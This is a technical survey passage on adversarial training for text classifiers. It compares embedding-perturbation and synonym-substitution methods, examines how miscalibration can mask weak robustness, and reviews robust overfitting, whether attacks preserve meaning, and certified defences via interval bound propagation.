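*SMART* (2019) penalizes a model for changing its output when its embeddings move slightly, and reports higher scores than FreeLB on six of the eight tasks. The win on MRPC seems to come from mixing up two measures. *SMART* lists FreeLB's 91.4 as an F1 score, but Zhu and colleagues reported it as accuracy, and *SMART*'s own accuracy was 89.2%.

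### Augmented texts, replaced words or shifted embeddings

GLUE scores don't show whether the same training also makes a model harder to attack. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, measured both for BERT on IMDB and on the short film reviews of MR. They compared ordinary training with seven alternatives of three kinds:

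- **Data augmentation** adds altered texts before training starts, without trying to fool the model. SSMBA masks words and lets a language model fill the gaps, and back-translation translates a text into another language and back.
- **Input-text training** uses replacements from an attack: A2T, a version of A2T that takes its replacements from a masked language model, or BERT-Attack.
- **Embedding training** uses three-step PGD with a limit of 0.003. One version trains on the correct label for the shifted text. The other, called local distribution smoothness (LDS), penalizes any difference between the predictions for the original and shifted texts.

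They attacked each model with TextFooler, A2T, PSO and BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT. They also tested the models on Yelp reviews, which none had seen in training. In the table, the first two columns give the average success rate of the four attacks, so lower is better, and the rest give clean accuracy:

| Training | Attacks, IMDB | Attacks, MR | IMDB | MR | Trained on IMDB, tested on Yelp | Trained on MR, tested on Yelp |
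|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8% | 62.0% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| SSMBA | 61.0% | 60.3% | 93.5% | 85.2% | 91.2% | 87.7% |
| Back-translation | 41.6% | 56.5% | 93.4% | 85.0% | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| A2T | 59.5% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 83.6% | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| A2T, masked-model version | 49.2% | 57.2% | 92.7% | 83.9% | 89.2% | 81.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 52.6% | 56.1% | 92.6% | 84.6% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
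| LDS | 71.4% | 61.5% | 93.2% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 81.8% |
| PGD | 66.2% | 60.5% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 92.1% | 88.2% |

Altinisik and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that input-text training gives the best robustness and embedding training the best accuracy on new texts. On IMDB, the most robust method was instead back-translation, which had the lowest attack success rate and took about an eighth of A2T's training time. The claim about accuracy is true of PGD but not of LDS, which lowered the MR model's accuracy on Yelp by 5.3 points.

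On IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, two accuracies near 93% have to differ by about 0.4 points to exceed sampling error. The losses from input-text training, 0.8 to 0.9 points, are larger than that, but PGD's gain of 0.3 points is not. PGD's gain of 1.3 points on MR is also too small if the test set was the usual one of about a thousand reviews. The rise in accuracy across all four columns is better evidence for PGD. Altinisik and colleagues believe they were the first to report such a gain in language models trained on embedding shifts, although Miyato and colleagues had seen it in 2016.

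To explain PGD's gain, they examined which neurons respond to which parts of speech after training on a separate grammar task. For the neurons most closely linked to each part of speech, they listed the words that activated them most strongly and counted how many were that part of speech. Over the eight categories listed, the share was 46% after ordinary training, 53% after LDS and 66% after PGD, but for past-tense verbs it fell from 100% to zero with both methods. A predictor that used only the ten most relevant neurons was 34.2% accurate after ordinary training and 35.3% after PGD. These results only weakly support the idea that more specialized neurons explain better sentiment classification.

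### Do large embedding shifts improve both?

In their benchmark, Li and colleagues report that enlarging the embedding perturbation improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. But the PGD model of Altinisik and colleagues was easier to fool with TextFooler than their ordinarily trained model. On IMDB, TextFooler's success rate was 94.7% after PGD and 80.6% after ordinary training.

Perturbation size explains much of the conflict. Altinisik and colleagues used a limit of 0.003, less than a third of the smallest limit in the benchmark, 0.01. Even the 0.01 limit raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by only 2.7 points on AG News, so 0.003 would be expected to give almost no protection. Their results therefore don't support the general conclusion that language models need input-text training to become robust. It remains unclear why PGD did worse than ordinary training.

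The claim by Li and colleagues is also too strong, at least for clean accuracy. With FreeLB on AG News, clean accuracy was 95.4% with a perturbation limit of 0.01, 95.5% with a limit of 0.1, and 94.9% without an effective limit. The last figure is the lowest of the three, though still above the 94.5% from ordinary training. On IMDB, PGD with its usual settings and FreeLB++ both reached 93.2%, but FreeLB++, which uses larger perturbations, was much more robust.

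### Clean accuracy across studies

The table gives each method's change in clean accuracy from ordinary training, in percentage points. Embedding limits apply to a whole text unless stated otherwise:

| Method | Source | Model and data | Size of the perturbation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | *SMART* | BERT-base; RTE, MNLI | 0.00001 per coordinate | +7.7, +1.1 |
| PGD | Altinisik and colleagues | BERT; IMDB, MR | 0.003 | +0.3, +1.3 |
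| PGD | Li and colleagues | BERT; AG News | 0.01, 0.1, no limit | +0.4, +0.8, +0.7 |
| FreeLB | Li and colleagues | BERT; AG News | 0.01, 0.1, no limit | +0.9, +1.0, +0.4 |
| FreeLB | Zhu and colleagues | RoBERTa-large; RTE, MNLI | 0.15, 0.2 | +1.5, +0.4 |
| FAT | Yang and colleagues | BERT and RoBERTa; four datasets | One step of 0.2 | Within 0.5 either way |
| FreeLB++ | Li and colleagues | BERT; AG News, IMDB | No limit; 30 and 10 steps | +0.6, +1.1 |
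| Single step | Miyato and colleagues | Recurrent network; IMDB | 5.0, with embeddings about 16 long | +1.2 |
| A2T | Yoo and Qi | BERT; four datasets | Real synonyms, strict filters | −0.1 to +0.5 |
| ATFL | Wang and colleagues | Older networks; three datasets | Up to 25% of words | −1.3 to −0.1 |
| DNE | Li and colleagues | BERT; AG News, IMDB | Mixtures of synonyms and their synonyms | −0.6, −1.7 |
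| ASCC | Li and colleagues | BERT; AG News, IMDB | Mixtures of synonyms | −2.2, −4.3 |

Adversarial training that perturbs embeddings mostly raises accuracy on unmodified text, while training on synonym substitutions mostly lowers it. Results for A2T conflict. Yoo and Qi found small gains on IMDB and MR, but Altinisik and colleagues measured losses of 0.9 and 1.7 points on the same datasets with the published settings.

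Single entries in the table deserve little weight. FreeLB scored 94.7% on AG News in the benchmark's main results but 95.4% in the test of different limits, at the limit Li and colleagues describe as typical. That 0.7-point gap is as large as most of the AG News gains in the table.

### Regularization on small datasets

Regularization means restraining a model during training so that it doesn't fit accidental features of the training texts. Altinisik and colleagues use a one-number model that shows how embedding shifts can do this. The model predicts $\theta x$ for a value $y$, and LDS adds a penalty for the change in the prediction when $x$ shifts by $\delta$. The loss and its minimum are

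$$\sum_i\Big[(\theta x_i-y_i)^2+\theta^2\delta^2\Big],\qquad \theta=\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i\,(x_i^2+\delta^2)}.$$

Without the penalty, the $\delta^2$ in the denominator disappears. If ordinary fitting gives a slope of 0.5, the average of $x^2$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the penalty reduces the slope to $0.5/1.04=0.48$. Fitting with this penalty is called ridge regression, a standard way to keep a model from fitting noise too closely. It helps most when there are few examples, because noise then affects the fit more.

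*SMART* provides the best evidence for this explanation, because its method has two parts that can run separately. One is the penalty on small embedding shifts. The other perturbs nothing and keeps each update close to earlier versions of the model. The table shows BERT's accuracy with each:

| Training | RTE (2,500 examples) | MNLI (393,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| Embedding penalty only | 71.2% | 85.4% |
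| Restrained updates only | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Both | 71.2% | 85.6% |

On RTE, restraining the updates without any perturbation produced 7.3 points of the 7.7-point gain. For a 44-word text in BERT, a limit of 0.00001 per coordinate keeps the whole perturbation shorter than 0.002, while moderately common words are about 1.16 from their nearest neighbors, so the gain can't have come from learning about synonyms.

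Another experiment in *SMART* varied the amount of data within one task. Adding the method to a model already trained on several tasks raised accuracy on SNLI by 0.6 points with about 550 training examples, 0.8 with 5,500, 0.3 with 55,000 and 0.1 with 549,000. On SciTail, a smaller set of science questions, the gains were between 0.2 and 0.4 points, with no clear trend.

Adversarial training can also improve results on unmodified text when training data are plentiful. On MNLI, the embedding penalty added 0.9 points, while restrained updates added only 0.3. *SMART* also improved most on MNLI sentences whose human labellers disagreed, so it may make a model less overconfident about ambiguous texts. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, one-step PGD raised the average score of a BERT-sized search model from 57.0 to 58.1, and that of a larger model that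 reorders search results from 61.5 to 62.2. The experimenters chose the perturbation size that gave the lowest loss on clean development data, which made a gain more likely.

Chen and colleagues give a related explanation from earlier work, that fine-tuning damages general knowledge the model had already learned and adversarial training limits the damage. The success of *SMART*'s restrained updates is equally consistent with this explanation and with ordinary overfitting, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

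### Perturbations too small to conflict with the task

A model has to give up some accuracy if training demands the same answer for two inputs that need different ones. Small embedding shifts don't demand this. Suppose two texts differ in one word and the two words' embeddings are a distance $d$ apart. The balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the texts stay separate as long as

$$\varepsilon<\frac d2.$$

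With BERT's average distances to neighboring words, that allows a limit of about 0.39 for the most frequent words and 0.58 for moderately common ones. Most of the limits in the table are lower, so a model's output could be constant inside every ball and still differ between the texts.

This explains why a loss is avoidable in text, but it doesn't fully explain the contrast with images. The pixel changes used in image training are also too small to alter what a person sees, yet training on them lowered CIFAR-10 classifiers' accuracy on unmodified images by about 8 points. Part of the remaining difference may come from how much robustness the training produces. PGD made those classifiers far more robust, whereas the PGD model of Altinisik and colleagues kept its clean accuracy but gained no resistance to TextFooler.

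FreeLB++ doesn't fit this account as well, since it gained 32 points of accuracy under TextFooler on AG News and 0.6 points on clean text. But the result may depend on the model. *GenFighter* (2024) reports that FreeLB++ significantly degraded performance on AG News and SST-2, most visibly with RoBERTa, and omits it from the RoBERTa comparisons on both datasets. Li and colleagues tuned FreeLB++ on BERT, and the same steps may be too long for a model whose embeddings are spaced differently.

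### Synonym regions that merge different meanings

Synonym-based training can create the conflict that small balls avoid. If a list wrongly treats two words as interchangeable, the model learns to ignore a real difference in meaning. ASCC and DNE have the largest losses in the table, and both lost more on IMDB than on AG News. Confusing "good" with "bad" ruins a sentiment classifier but rarely changes the topic of a news item, so merged meanings should reduce accuracy more on IMDB. IMDB reviews are also much longer, which could contribute to the gap.

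Much like Yoo and Qi, Altinisik and colleagues say that real replacements reduce accuracy because some of them change the meaning and make the training label wrong. Their augmentation methods, which rewrite words based on the whole sentence, lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

A synonym list that improves defence can also lower clean accuracy more. When Li and colleagues gave the defenders the attackers' synonyms on AG News, clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.4% for ASCC, from 93.9% to 93.4% for DNE and from 94.3% to 93.8% for SAFER. Each drop is close to sampling error, but accuracy fell in all three. Antonyms are an unlikely cause, because the attackers' list came from counter-fitted vectors, which are designed to separate antonyms from synonyms, and the defenders' own list did not. Near-synonyms that don't fit the context may matter more, though the benchmark doesn't test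 this.

### When clean accuracy falls

Training on shifted embeddings starts to reduce clean accuracy when the shifts become large. FAT's clean accuracy fell as its step size grew towards 1.0, and FreeLB lost some of its gain on AG News when Li and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size. Taking more steps has a similar effect if the total size is not capped. In the benchmark, clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, well before accuracy under attack did, so developers who take more steps face the same trade-off between the two as in image models. However, FreeLB++ at 30 steps still had higher clean accuracy than ordinary BERT.

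Combining several kinds of adversarial training can also hurt performance on unmodified text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, on a combination of embedding shifts, word-piece swaps, typing errors and inserted sentences. At high strength, the loss on clean data was worse than with ordinary training.

In synonym-based training, the breadth of the synonym list affects accuracy on unmodified text more than the step size does. A2T's strict filters kept the change in accuracy small in Yoo and Qi's tests, while ASCC's mixtures lowered accuracy on IMDB by 4.3 points. A model can lose little accuracy on the dataset it was trained on and much more on others. Training with BERT-Attack lowered accuracy on MR by 0.7 points, but the same model lost 6.7 points on Yelp.

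## How much of the measured robustness is real?

Accuracy under attack is measured by searching for word replacements that change the model's answer. If the search fails, the text counts as correctly classified, even if some permitted replacement would have changed the answer. An attack therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness, and the true figure may be far lower, as *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) points out for image classifiers. A defence can raise its score by removing a weakness or by making it harder to find. The scores also assume that the altered texts still deserve their original labels, which human readers often dispute.

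### How extreme confidence hides a weakness

Most synonym attacks search for replacements that lower the model's confidence in the correct label, and accumulate them until the predicted label changes. Suppose a model with two labels gives a text logits of $(4, 0)$, which makes it 98.2% confident in the first label, the correct one. One replacement lowers the first logit to 3 and the confidence to 95.3%, while another lowers the logit to 3.9 and the confidence to 98.0%. A greedy attack keeps the first replacement and continues from there.

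A developer can hide this difference by dividing the logits by a low temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}.$$

With $T=0.1$, the three values of the first logit become 40, 30 and 39. The probability of the wrong label is now less than one in a trillion in every case, and software that stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers rounds the correct label's probability to exactly 100%, so the attack can no longer distinguish the two replacements. But dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so this model still misclassifies every text that the original did.

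Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested how overconfidence affects the measured robustness of DeBERTa on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes (called MR in other papers). A model is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. Making DeBERTa extremely overconfident raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4% without changing its prediction for any possible text. The two versions also produced very different rankings of which words to attack first, with an average correlation of 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order.

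Extremely low confidence can also disrupt an attack. With a very high temperature, DeBERTa's average confidence in its chosen label was 50.00007%. The high temperature raised accuracy under TextFooler by only 3 points on Rotten Tomatoes, but from 31.6% to 59.2% on AG News.

### What remains after a temperature correction

Developers can make a model overconfident by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed this when they adapted DDi-AT, an image method, to text. The adapted method combines the gradients from several perturbations of each text. They traced the overconfidence to a step that divides the model's parameter gradient by its length at every update. This probably gives batches that the model already classifies correctly as much influence as batches it gets wrong, so its confidence keeps growing. PGD's ascent steps also divide a gradient by its length, but they use the embedding gradient,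 and the division affects only the perturbation.

An attacker who can see the logits can undo the effect as follows:

1. Choose the temperature that makes the model's probabilities fit the correct labels best on a set of unmodified texts.
2. Attack a copy of the model that uses this temperature.
3. Give the altered texts to the original model.

Raina and colleagues also tried a slower version that chooses the temperature at which a trial attack does the most damage. It was needed for the underconfident model, where the simpler correction didn't work. The table shows accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes before and after the simpler correction, averaged over three training runs:

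| Model | TextFooler: before | TextFooler: after | PWWS: before | PWWS: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, made overconfident | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary, normalized updates | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD, normalized updates | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |
| PGD | 19.9% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 26.7% |
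| FreeLB | 19.5% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 24.4% |

DDi-AT seemed to gain 38.7 points under TextFooler, but the gain was only about half a point after the correction. A version with seven ascent steps instead of three kept more of its gain, and its corrected accuracy under PWWS was 31.2%.

PGD and FreeLB without normalized updates lost almost nothing, so miscalibration does not explain their small gains of 6 and 4 points under PWWS. Their gains under TextFooler are within sampling error. On a set of Twitter messages labelled by emotion, neither method improved on ordinary training under either attack.

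These were mild versions of both methods, with five steps of 0.03. Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, so its large benchmark gains still need the same check. So do FAT's scores, because they came from long training, which tends to raise a model's confidence. FAT kept part of its gain under GBDA, but that attack relies on gradients, and extreme confidence can make gradients as well as confidence scores less useful to an attacker.

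The corrected figures for ASCC, which Raina and colleagues also tested, may not be reliable. Accuracy with both normalized updates and the correction matches accuracy with neither to two decimal places. The variation between training runs also matches under all four attacks. Separate training runs would hardly ever produce such a match, so the same results may have been printed twice.

### A high temperature during training

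Raina and colleagues also used temperature to produce robustness that remains after the correction. When the logits are divided by a large number during training, they must be further apart for the loss to be low. An attack may then have to change the logits more to make another label score higher than the correct one.

Raising the temperature of ordinary training from the usual 1 to 200 increased corrected accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS. Clean accuracy fell by 1 point. The gains under attack were larger than those from PGD or FreeLB in the same study and required no extra passes. Adding PGD or FreeLB at this temperature did not raise accuracy further.

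Raising the training temperature doesn't always improve robustness. On AG News, a training temperature of 20 lowered corrected accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. When Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 of the texts, the same temperature raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. They don't know why the results differ.

The best methods in Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark also use a high training temperature. If the finished model runs without that temperature, its logits are far too large and it will be overconfident. Uncorrected scores for these methods could therefore reflect masking as well as real robustness.

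### Is logit pairing hiding something?

ATFL, which uses logit pairing, lost only one point of accuracy on AG News with a CNN and scored 88.0% under all five attacks. Masking can produce similar scores. When Raina and colleagues made an ordinary DeBERTa model overconfident without changing its predictions, its accuracy on AG News rose to 84.8% under TextFooler and 88.2% under PWWS.

Logit pairing also has a poor record with images. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced it as a defence on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and claimed 27.9% accuracy under an attack that left a PGD-trained classifier with 1.5%. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) ran PGD on the published model for up to 1,000 steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The attack needed more steps because the loss around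 each image was bumpier than in an ordinary model. The method's developers replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released.

This doesn't settle the matter for ATFL, because the image method that Engstrom and colleagues analyzed trained on correct labels only for the original images, while ATFL also trains on correct labels for the altered texts. Mosbach and colleagues tested clean and adversarial logit pairing on three image datasets. Clean logit pairing failed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell from 62.4% under default PGD to 4.1% under an attack with larger steps, more steps and 10,000 random starts. When they added adversarial logit pairing to ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under the strongest attack changed by between −2.3 and +4.1 percentage points in six comparisons.

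Most of ATFL's robustness comes from adversarial training rather than pairing, but with pairing, all five attacks tested by Wang and colleagues left the CNN with exactly the same accuracy. Without pairing, its accuracy ranged from 75.0% to 85.5% depending on the attack, and the improved genetic attack did the most damage, as it did against ordinary models. Either the model trained with pairing hardly distinguishes between synonyms, so a better search finds nothing more, or something blocks all five attacks.

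Three of the attacks, including the genetic one, don't use gradients, so the bumpy loss that gave PGD misleading gradients on images would not affect them in the same way. They left the CNN with the same accuracy as the two attacks that use gradients, so misleading gradients are unlikely to explain the whole result. Attacks also did more damage to ATFL-trained CNNs on Yahoo! Answers and IMDB, so nothing blocks them completely.

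Gradient-free attacks still rely on the model's confidence scores, and overconfidence in DeBERTa disrupted PWWS, among other attacks. Pairing favors logits that are close together, so low confidence is a more likely problem than overconfidence. The ordinary label loss limits this by penalizing low confidence in the right answer. Wang and colleagues don't report ATFL's confidence, so masking remains possible.

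The CNN trained with ATFL correctly classified at least 88.0% of texts altered to fool ordinary models. But the ordinary CNN also correctly classified 77.5% to 84.5% of the texts made to fool the other two networks. Raina and colleagues likewise found that texts made to fool one model don't reveal masking well in another. DDi-AT had 52.5% accuracy on texts that TextFooler had made against ordinary DeBERTa, but 18.4% when attacked directly with the corrected temperature.

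A temperature-corrected attack on ATFL would be a simple first check. An exhaustive search of short texts would be more conclusive. With six replaceable words and four synonyms for each, there are

$$5^6=15{,}625$$

versions of a text, which would take about 16 seconds to check at a thousand texts a second. Such a search needs only the predicted labels, so confidence can't mislead it. If it found many more failures than the five attacks did, some of ATFL's measured robustness would be masking. For longer texts, a large random sample of synonym combinations could provide a weaker version of the same test. Replacing averaged predictions with votes, which raised SAFER's score so much in the benchmark, would not help a model under either test unless its predicted labels also changed.

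### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also fail to carry over from the training texts to new ones, a problem known as robust overfitting. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) trained BERT on SST-2 for up to 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, which adds terms from information theory to adversarial training. Throughout training, they attacked the embeddings with ten-step PGD. The loss on perturbed training texts fell to zero within a few epochs, while the loss on perturbed test texts kept rising.

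Zhu and Rao attribute the measured robustness to memorization. When they attacked the training texts from new random starts, the FreeLB and TAVAT models still classified nearly all of them correctly. When the attack ran for more than ten steps, the loss on those texts rose sharply. The models had learned to resist perturbations of the training size on the training texts, but much of that resistance did not extend beyond those conditions.

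A rising test loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model makes more mistakes. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.3, and if it gives the correct label 0.1%, the loss is 6.9, but the prediction is wrong in both cases. Growing overconfidence can therefore raise the loss without changing any predictions.

This may help explain an apparent conflict with the FAT experiments, where longer training seemed to improve accuracy under TextFooler. If a model becomes more confident with every epoch, its loss on the texts it gets wrong could rise and TextFooler's search for adversarial substitutions could become harder, with no change in real robustness. Neither set of experiments tests this explanation, but correcting the temperature after each epoch would test it.

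Standard remedies for overfitting did little. Weight decay, which keeps the model's parameters small, did not stop the test loss from rising. Very heavy dropout stopped the rise but left accuracy under PGD low. Flooding, the technique behind Flooding-X, worked better. With a floor of 0.1, the test loss no longer rose for any of the three methods, and accuracy under PGD improved.

The benefit was less clear under TextFooler. The table gives accuracy under attack for BERT on SST-2 and for a newer version of DeBERTa on AG News:

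| Training | SST-2 | SST-2, with flooding | AG News | AG News, with flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.0% | – | 12.6% | – |
| FreeLB | 8.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% |
| TAVAT | 14.6% | 11.2% | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| InfoBERT | 6.3% | 6.8% | 27.5% | 29.5% |

Flooding raised accuracy for FreeLB and InfoBERT but lowered it for TAVAT. On SST-2, which has 872 test sentences, the changes for FreeLB and TAVAT barely exceed sampling error. Overfitting to PGD perturbations therefore seems to explain little of the weakness against word replacements. Flooding also makes a model less confident, which could make TextFooler's search easier and hide some of flooding's benefit.

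Zhu and Rao also tested flooding without adversarial training. At three floors, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was between 4.1% and 7.5%, no better than with ordinary training. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that flooding alone makes BERT robust, and adds to the mixed results for Flooding-X in later comparisons.

### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Jin and colleagues presented TextFooler as an attack that preserves meaning and grammar. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that earlier surveys were too lenient because they asked people how similar two texts were, and texts that differ in a few words can look similar but mean different things. Their own survey asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and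 the 2018 genetic attack 2.70, both below 4, which would mean people generally agreed. A grammar checker also found more errors after the attack than before in half of TextFooler's texts.

Some of the changes were severe. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A model that changes its answer from positive to negative here is arguably classifying the new text correctly.

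Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but required replacements to be closer in meaning and to pass the grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The attacks that still worked were harder to dismiss. For example, in a review that began "Skip the film", changing only "film" to "films" turned BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* reaches a harsher conclusion, that 96% to 99% of the texts produced by four attacks on BERT did not preserve meaning. This figure combines human ratings of individual replacements with a probability calculation, which can make an attack look much worse than judging whole texts would. If people accepted 40% of replacements and each text had four independent ones, all four would be acceptable in only $0.4^4=2.6\%$ of texts.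 But a long review can keep its overall meaning despite one poor word. The same paper reports that training on similar altered data, together with an extra processing step after the model's prediction, reduced the attacks' success rates to below 5%.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang (2022) also found that four widely used ways of choosing replacement words produce many invalid ones. One cause is that attacks using WordNet ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses, so they accept synonyms of its other senses.

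Studies like Ivgi and Berant's, which ask people about the answer rather than the wording, give more favorable results. *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (2022) tested synonym attacks on models that answer questions about images. On average, 82.0% of the people surveyed thought the replacement left the correct answer unchanged, 9.6% thought it changed the answer and the rest were unsure.

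*Double Perturbation* (2021) slightly edits a text until one further synonym swap changes the model's answer, then has people judge the sentiment before and after that swap. People gave the same answer both times for 71% of 100 such texts. When the same swap was made in the original texts, where it did not fool the model, the figure was 85%. People's answers therefore changed more often when the model's did, which suggests that some of the model's apparent errors reflected a real change in meaning.

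Language models could make such checks cheaper. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) had people and language models rate attacked news headlines for fluency and meaning. It notes that the models may not have seen such abnormal text in training, so their ratings need to be checked against people's ratings before the models can replace human raters.

### Are worst-case tests still useful?

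The usual reply is that a worst-case test should also include unpolished text, because attackers don't always need good grammar. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who alters an illegally shared document to get it past a filter. Readers know about the changes and don't mind them as long as they can still understand the text. Clumsy but understandable replacements are a fair test of such a filter.

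Broad tests also have an advantage, because if no replacement on a loose list changes a model's answer, no replacement on a stricter list drawn from it can either.

The argument is weaker when a model fails, because the replacement may have changed the correct answer. It is also weaker when the aim is a perfect score, because someone who read every text correctly would change their answer when "riveting" became "baffling", and the test would count that as an error. Morris and colleagues also found that training on TextFooler's texts lowered the model's accuracy, while training on texts from their stricter attack did not.

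Strict attacks also leave less room for improvement, because a defence can gain at most about 20 points against an attack that succeeds on fewer than 20% of texts. If the stricter attack succeeded that rarely on AG News, at least 12 of the 32 points that FreeLB++ gained there in the benchmark would depend on replacements that the stricter attack rejects.

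## How does adversarial training compare with defences that give guarantees?

Adversarial training gives no guarantee about replacements that its search never tries, and an attack used to test the model can miss the same ones. For short texts, researchers can measure how much an attack misses by testing the model on every permitted version.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this with small convolutional networks on SST, a set of film-review sentences. They allowed up to three changes per sentence, either synonyms from a paraphrase database or typing errors that hit a neighboring key. A sentence could have up to 5,136 versions with synonyms and 1.4 million with typing errors. The adversarial training used HotFlip, a gradient-based attack. In the "all versions" columns, a sentence counts as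 correct only if the model classifies every version correctly. The last row shows a method designed to give guarantees, explained below:

| Training | Typos: clean | Typos: HotFlip | Typos: all versions | Synonyms: clean | Synonyms: HotFlip | Synonyms: all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
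| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Adversarial training looked highly effective against typing errors when tested with the HotFlip attack, with 74.9% accuracy, but that figure fell by two thirds when Huang and colleagues tried every permitted version of each sentence. With synonyms, HotFlip overstated robustness by only 2.2 points. Training for guarantees improved robustness to synonyms by 1.9 points over adversarial training but lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points. The test sentences, from SST, are short and have few synonyms, so they are easy to search. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of $10^{31}$ permitted versions for IMDB reviews, which is too many to try them all and measure how much an attack misses.

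### A lower limit and an upper limit

The true robust accuracy is the share of texts that a model classifies correctly in every permitted version. Certified accuracy counts only the texts for which a proof succeeds, so for any one list of synonyms,

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}.$$

On 1,000 IMDB reviews, a CNN that Jia and colleagues trained for guarantees had a certified accuracy of 74.2% and an accuracy of 75.0% under the genetic attack, so its accuracy against the worst allowed replacements lies between the two. A CNN trained on random replacements had a certified accuracy of 0.3% and an accuracy of 35.2% under the attack. Its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere in that range, because failing to prove that a prediction is robust doesn't show that a damaging replacement exists.

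### Interval bound propagation

Both teams used interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries the range of all allowed replacements through the network. In the version by Jia and colleagues, each coordinate of a word's embedding gets a lowest value $l_j$ and a highest value $u_j$ over the word and its synonyms. Together these ranges form a box around the synonyms. For a neuron that computes $z=\sum_j a_jx_j+b$, the lowest possible output is

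$$\underline z=\sum_{a_j\ge0}a_jl_j+\sum_{a_j<0}a_ju_j+b,$$

and swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the highest.

Take the earlier example, with "funny" at $(0,0)$, "comical" at $(1.0,0.2)$, "amusing" at $(0.8,-0.4)$ and "laughable" at $(0.6,0.8)$. The first coordinate ranges from 0 to 1.0 and the second from −0.4 to 0.8. Suppose a neuron has weights $(2,-1)$ and $b=0.5$, and the model labels the review positive when the output is above zero. The limits are

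$$\underline z=2\times0-0.8+0.5=-0.3,\qquad \overline z=2\times1.0+0.4+0.5=2.9.$$

The proof fails because the range includes negative numbers, even though the outputs for the four words are all positive (0.5, 2.3, 2.5 and 0.9). The lower limit of −0.3 comes from a corner of the box, $(0,0.8)$, that matches no word. If $b$ were 1.0, the lower limit would be 0.2 and the proof would succeed.

Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in the first layer by passing each single replacement through that layer and recording the lowest and highest outputs, which here gives the exact range of 0.5 to 2.5. To cover several replacements, they multiply each shift from the original output by the number of replacements allowed. Their guarantee therefore holds up to a stated number of replacements, while Jia and colleagues' guarantee holds even if every word changes at once.

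The slack grows with each later layer because IBP does not account for how the layer's inputs are related. If two neurons always have the same output, somewhere between 0.5 and 2.5, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −2.0 to 2.0. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that for BERT the intervals become too loose to use.

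The training loss combines the ordinary loss with an upper limit on the worst-case loss:

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(x,y)+\kappa\,\overline L(x,y).$$

To compute $\overline L$, the method gives the correct label its lowest possible logit and every other label its highest. Minimizing $\overline L$ makes the model more robust and also tightens the intervals, which is why the two limits for the CNN are so close. Training starts with very narrow ranges and widens them gradually. When Jia and colleagues used the full ranges from the start, certified accuracy fell by 5 points. The model also learns a transformation of each word vector that makes the synonyms fit a box better. Without this transformation, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

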